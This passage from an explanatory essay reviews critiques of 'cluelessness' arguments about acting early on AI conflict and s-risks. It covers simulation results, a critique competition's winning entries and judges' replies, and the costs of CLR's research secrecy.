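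Another reply is that some events could fix the course of the future for a very long time. In the beginner's guide, DiGiovanni suggests that if one such outcome is much more likely to involve s-risks than another, people need only predict what will make that outcome less likely in the near term. They could also put later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks. But *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which he co-wrote, argues that knowing which outcomes are bad isn't enough, because attempts to avoid them can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

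The case for acting early on AI conflict depends on lasting commitments, so this is a serious problem for it. The case is strongest when there are few steps, as when a developer simply avoids a rule that would forbid its AI from ever adopting an SPI.

People might also become less clueless by acting and seeing what happens. *The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay that Claude Fable 5 wrote for a software engineer to enter in a contest, tests this with simulations. One agent took a safe option whenever it couldn't show that another was better. It never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. Another agent was just as uncertain but picked at random among the options it couldn't rank. It soon learned which were good and did as well as an agent that used precise probabilities. But in a separate simulation where nobody saw the consequences, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin.

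The essay also compares keeping a familiar option, worth 1 unit a step, with trying a new one. The new option is either worth 2 units a step or causes a single loss of 50, and one try reveals which. Over 100 steps, it is worth trying if the chance that it is good is above about 34 per cent. Over 500 steps, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent, so someone who knows only that the chance is between 15 and 90 per cent should try it.

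DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. He also pointed out that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse a conclusion, and that nobody knows how long we have to benefit from what we learn. The simulations support experiments on how present AI systems bargain, since researchers can see the results, but they give little support to acting on guesses about distant civilisations, where nobody can see the consequences.

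The essay was one of 76 entries in a competition for critiques of cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that we can rule out some choices even if we are clueless. If an action is not the best option on any reasonable set of probabilities, then choosing at random among some of the other actions has a higher expected value on every such set. Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but replied that an action that passes this test may still look terrible on other reasonable sets of probabilities.

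Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that a single probability that reverses the ranking of two actions shouldn't be enough to make them incomparable. He proposed degrees of preference, with an example formula that divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the donation example, the nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wishes are worth exactly 6. The result is 28.5/37.5, or 0.76 in favour of the wishes. But if the highest reasonable chance of running out of resources were 40 per cent instead of 80, the nets would range from 0 to 15 and come out ahead by 0.2. Clifton's main doubt was about this sensitivity to the limits of the ranges, which he thinks are hopelessly vague.

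The judges did not award a special prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding response, and the winning essays did not change their minds much. Two of the three judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had co-written *Bracketing Cluelessness*, so the panel's verdict is only modest evidence that the critiques fail.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping dangerous findings private can prevent some of these harms, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the research deserves their money or time. The acausal safety team shares its detailed case for urgency only on request. On Manifund, it also asked readers to get in touch if they wanted to know about interest from AI companies or the team's record of persuading important people.

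CLR publishes its theorems on SPIs and most of its experiments with language models. Much of its research on when to intervene remains private, as does its code for testing how models reason about SPIs, although it offers access to collaborators. Some of this private work may not be hazardous, since researchers also keep work private because it is unfinished.

Secrecy is unusually harmful in a subject like this because claims about acausal trade can't be tested by experiment. A chemist who keeps a dangerous result private can still discover a mistake when an experiment fails, but here criticism is one of the few ways to find errors. If only people who already accept the premises read the arguments, they may all miss the same mistake or exaggerate how dangerous the ideas are, and outsiders would have no way to correct them.

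Funders who don't check the arguments have to trust the people who make them, as Larsen did, partly because of references. References can show that researchers are careful and honest, but not that their work is urgent or that they will make progress. The acausal safety team could publish its case for urgency without the hazardous details, or show the full version to sceptics who agreed to report only whether it had persuaded them.
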